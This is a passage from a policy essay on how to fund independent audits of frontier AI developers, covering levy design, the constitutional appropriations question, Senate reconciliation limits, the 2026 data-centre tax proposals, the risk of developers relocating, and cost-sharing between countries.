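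A compute levy based on an audit budget would work much like the telephone fund. A private nonprofit makes that fund's forecasts, which the majority accepted because the FCC has the final decision. An independent audit fund could likewise propose its own budget, but a government body should probably approve the charge. That would make it harder to protect the fund from the government.

The telephone fund's charge rose from about 6 per cent of the companies' interstate and international revenue in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2025, partly because customers moved to services that the charge doesn't cover. The base of an audit levy on one kind of chip could shrink in the same way if developers switched to other kinds.

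The government also needs legal authority to spend the money it collects. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, but Congress doesn't have to pass one every year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, takes its money from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a legal limit. Lenders claimed that this was unconstitutional because the bureau never had to ask Congress for its budget. In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two, holding that an appropriation needs only to identify a source of public money and authorise spending it for stated purposes.

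A clause based on these rulings might read: "Each year the Secretary shall collect from large developers, in proportion to their chip-hours, an amount sufficient to pay for the audits this Act requires, but not more than $250 million. The fund may spend this money without further appropriation." The cap isn't strictly necessary after *Consumers' Research*, but it would make the clause easier to defend.

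A lawful source of money can still be politically fragile. In 2025, Congress cut the limit on what the CFPB can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. The Trump administration then argued that the bureau couldn't draw any money because the Federal Reserve had no earnings of the right kind. A federal judge rejected that argument in December 2025, but a bureau can't make long-term plans if its funding depends on court rulings.

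### A tax needs 51 votes and an audit mandate usually needs 60

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because a minority can otherwise block them with a filibuster. Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, requires only a simple majority. But under the Byrd rule, senators can strike a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other policy.

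A compute levy changes revenue, and paying auditors changes spending, so both could probably go into a budget bill. A rule that developers must admit auditors, hand over logs or publish findings has little direct effect on the budget. A party with 51 Senate votes might therefore be able to fund auditors but not require developers to let them in.

The levy could vary with a developer's cooperation. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing might pay 0.05 per cent, or $5 million, if it admitted an auditor chosen by the fund, and 2 per cent, or $200 million, if it refused. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, might well conclude that the higher rate was regulation presented as a tax. Alternatively, Congress could fund the audits and leave states such as Illinois to require developers to admit auditors.

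Republicans tried something similar in 2025, when the House put a ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal grants so that it would fit the rules for such bills. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Congress can impose a charge on an industry through reconciliation, but a later Congress may cancel or delay it. In 2022, Democrats used a budget reconciliation bill to impose a charge on methane from oil and gas facilities and to provide about $1.5 billion for monitoring and reducing those emissions. In 2025, before any company had paid the charge, a Republican Congress cancelled the rules for collecting it and postponed it until 2034.

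### Data-centre taxes after the midterms

Data centres were a major issue in the midterm elections of November 2026. Voters favoured limits in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-month, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. These results are striking, though the two law firms reporting them have an interest in making clients worry about new taxes.

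Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Akin expected them to have 55 or 56 Senate seats once Alaska was decided, four or five short of 60. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee, has the most prominent proposal. His August white paper suggested a tax on data-centre receipts at a low single-digit rate, as Becker reported in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (2026). The draft bill he later released with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, leaves the rate open and would also deny data centres several tax breaks.

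Other proposals differ in what they would charge and where the money would go. The table is based on Leddy's account in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

| Proposal | What it would charge | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Data-centre receipts | Undecided, though Wyden gives priority to people harmed by AI's effects on the economy |
| Salinas | Data-centre electricity, at one cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste and infrastructure |
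| Casar | Tokens, at a rate linked to unemployment | A trust fund for job programmes |
| Sanders | AI, more broadly than Casar | Payments to Americans, or whatever Congress decides |

None of these proposals, as Leddy and the two law firms describe them, reserves money for AI audits. A $200 million audit fund would need only about 11 per cent of the $1.76 billion a year that Andrea Salinas, a Democrat in the House, expects her electricity tax to raise. Wyden's bill offers the clearest opportunity to add such funding, because he asked for suggestions on how to spend the money. But audits would compete for funding with aid to displaced workers, housing and reducing the federal deficit.

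Public anger about data centres makes a tax easier to pass, but it might not create much support for funding auditors. People who vote against a data centre are often worried about their electricity bills, which an audit of a model's hacking skills won't lower.

Republicans have data-centre bills too. Senator Bernie Moreno wants a tax equal to whatever incentives a data centre gets from state and local governments, and Senator Josh Hawley would exclude data centres from a tax break for investment in poor areas. Akin thinks the easiest bipartisan deal would be to remove tax breaks. That would raise money for the general budget, but it wouldn't create a charge whose proceeds could be earmarked for auditors.

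Mayer Brown thinks a data-centre tax is unlikely to pass as a separate law, but sees several larger bills that could include it. Congress needs to find more than $100 billion for roads and other infrastructure, and has to raise the government's debt limit in the second half of 2027. Tax cuts on tips and overtime expire at the end of 2028, and President Trump wants to extend them. He could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

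The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculates that Wyden's receipts tax could push total taxes above 100 per cent of a data centre's profits in some places. It also objects that the draft treats different tax breaks as if they were all subsidies. Cato would repeal the research credit for every company, because that credit pays businesses to do something they might not otherwise do. But it regards the immediate deduction of equipment costs as neutral and thinks every industry should have it.

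An audit levy could avoid most of these objections by leaving existing tax breaks alone and keeping the rate very low. Cato could still object, correctly, that it singles out one industry. The best answer is that the money pays for examining that industry, just as charges on pipelines pay for examining pipelines.

### Would developers leave?

Opponents of data-centre taxes warn that investment will go abroad. Tax Foundation researchers made a similar argument about the Wyden and Warner proposals, which would not apply to foreign data centres, and Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute argued that blocking data centres would send jobs, tax revenue and geopolitical influence overseas, according to Leddy. These concerns are reasonable for large taxes or bans, but much less so for a levy as small as an audit fund needs.

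The audits might give a developer more reason to leave than the levy would, but moving its chips wouldn't necessarily exempt it. The New York and Illinois laws apply to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state, so a company that trained its model in Norway and sold it in Chicago would still need an audit. To escape the law, it would also have to give up its customers in Illinois, and few developers would give up the US market to avoid an audit.

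Trump has proposed taxing relocation to discourage it. In November 2026, he said that US technology companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", the Associated Press reported. He gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his own officials. He also urged American communities to welcome data centres and make the developers pay them. A new tax would need an act of Congress, so for now the threat is better evidence that he wants to keep data centres in the US than that such a tax is likely to become law.

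A congressional tax on overseas data centres would weaken the argument that a domestic levy drives investment abroad. But a tax high enough to stop companies from building abroad would also penalise those with good reasons to build there, such as serving local customers quickly or obeying local data laws. A low charge on worldwide compute would avoid that harm.

Other countries could charge American developers too, but they might face retaliation. In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax, which fell largely on American companies, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A fee limited to the cost of audits would be easier to defend than a tax that raised general revenue, although the EU's experience suggests that companies will contest even small fees.

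Countries would be harder to punish individually if they acted together. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that medium-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international system will be very hard to build until the US has a national one. Most leading AI developers are American, so foreign auditors would need access to offices and records controlled by US law.

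Governments would also have to avoid charging twice for the same work. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law if that law requires equivalent audits. Countries could similarly recognise one another's audits and divide the cost, for example by each market's share of the developer's sales. If a $22.5 million audit served three markets with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, they could collect $13.5 million, $6.75 million and $2.25 million. But each country would have to trust an auditor it hadn't chosen, and a government that suspected another of protecting its own developers would probably want to send its own team.
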